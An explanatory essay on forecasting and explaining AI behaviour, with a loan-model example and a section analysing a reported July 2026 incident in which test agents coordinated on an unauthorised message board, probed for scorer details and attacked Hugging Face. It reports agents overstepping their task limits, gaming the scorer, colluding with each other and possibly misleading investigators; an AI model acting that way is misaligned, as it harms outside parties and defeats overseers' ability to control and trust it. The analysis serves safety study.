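The first three methods predict more of what a supervisor needs to know than an explanation of one refusal does. Their accuracy is also easier to check, because each produces a number to compare with the result later. But none of them shows why the bank refused the applicant or what to change in a faulty model.

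Explanations can predict a model's behaviour better than past records can when those records don't cover the new conditions. If the supervisor knows that the loan model refuses people whose debt payments exceed 40% of their income, she can predict that refusals will rise when interest rates push up those payments, even if the bank has no data from such a period. She can rely on this prediction only if the model actually uses that rule and the bank keeps the same model.

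Knowing how a system works can also rule out some failures that testing can't. Suppose the bank stops its language model from writing interest rates and has ordinary software copy them from a database into every letter. The language model can then no longer invent a rate, and the bank doesn't need 3 million error-free letters to establish this. It still has to check that the software works and that the database is correct. Nobody can yet give a comparable guarantee about a large language model by reading its activations.

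### The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing AI agents on ExploitGym, a set of tasks in which an agent must exploit a specified software flaw. The agents were supposed to work alone. METR, an outside group that evaluates AI models, reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 agents exchanged messages on an unauthorised board, and that about 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. An unreleased research model powered around 95% of the agents involved, and GPT-5.6 Sol powered most or all of the rest.

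OpenAI attributed the attack to "a rare and unexpected confluence of events": impossible tasks, agents that kept working for a very long time, and messages that drew other agents away from their goals. It had some evidence for each. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any model, and these made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the board. Agents that could work longer were more likely to join the board. OpenAI also found that cheating and probing for unintended tools had earned rewards in training and had become more common as training went on.

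These are associations, and OpenAI's report describes no experiment that removed one of the three conditions at a time. Harder tasks also take longer, so it is hard to separate the effects of difficulty and persistence. The ingredients were also more common than "rare" suggests. In May, an agent in training had already left a note asking other agents for a file it lacked, and others had begun to exchange requests in the same way.

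The two investigations differ on what the agents were looking for. OpenAI says they tried to cheat by finding solutions, while METR concluded that they mainly sought clues about how the automatic scorer worked. Many were already confident that their tasks were impossible and had found a way to produce the answers the scorer required. But their written reasoning showed that they expected the scorer to check how they had obtained those answers, which it didn't. If OpenAI is right, hiding the solutions should remove much of the incentive to attack, but if METR is right, agents might still attack any organisation that they expected to hold information about the scorer.

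OpenAI stated its three-part explanation without qualification, after reviewing millions of records from training and testing. METR was more cautious. Its three investigators had six days at OpenAI's offices and about 1,300 records, many of them millions of words or word fragments long. They delegated much of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models under investigation. It made mistakes, and they could not rule out that it had misled them. They also could not run the main research model. The agreed questions excluded how the behaviour arose in training and whether the agents would have done worse things in other circumstances, and a forecast would need to cover both.

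OpenAI made a forecast about its products. It built a new test of how often a model attacks systems outside its task, and ran it with the system prompt and surrounding software that customers get. In experiments OpenAI called preliminary, the rate of attacks with this setup could be less than 1% of the rate with the simpler research setup. This is useful evidence that the behaviour depends on conditions, but OpenAI got it by changing the conditions and measuring again, not from the explanation of the July attack. OpenAI had stopped running the main research model on 25 July, so the experiments may have measured other models.

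A hundredfold reduction is also less reassuring if the starting rate is high. If 10% of runs went out of bounds under the research setup, 0.1% still would under the customer setup, or 1,000 in a million. Those failures might also cluster. METR found that more than 90% of the 533 agents active on the board before and during the attack quickly joined in. Treating them as 533 independent tests would be a serious mistake, because one agent's discovery changed what hundreds of others did.

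As tested, none of the three forecasting methods would probably have predicted the attack. Jones and colleagues studied separate questions, Zhou and colleagues predicted success at tasks, and Williams and colleagues mostly replayed single replies in ordinary chats. The agents' behaviour in May offered a better chance of warning, and OpenAI accepts that some early signals could have led it to respond sooner.

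If OpenAI's agents attacked another company, the explanation of the July attack could still be right, because impossible tasks, persistence and messages between agents could have caused the July attack even if something else caused the second. A second attack by agents with solvable tasks, short runs and no contact with each other would refute the broader claim that such attacks happen only when all three conditions are present. An attack under the customer setup would count against OpenAI's forecast, but one attack in ten million runs would count much less than one in a thousand.

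Investigators judging a later case would need to know which model was involved, what conditions it was running under and which safeguards were active. The Decoder reports that METR wants independent inquiries to answer these questions after such incidents. METR also wants them to establish whether particular training runs reinforced the behaviour and whether the developer's planned countermeasures would reliably address the causes.
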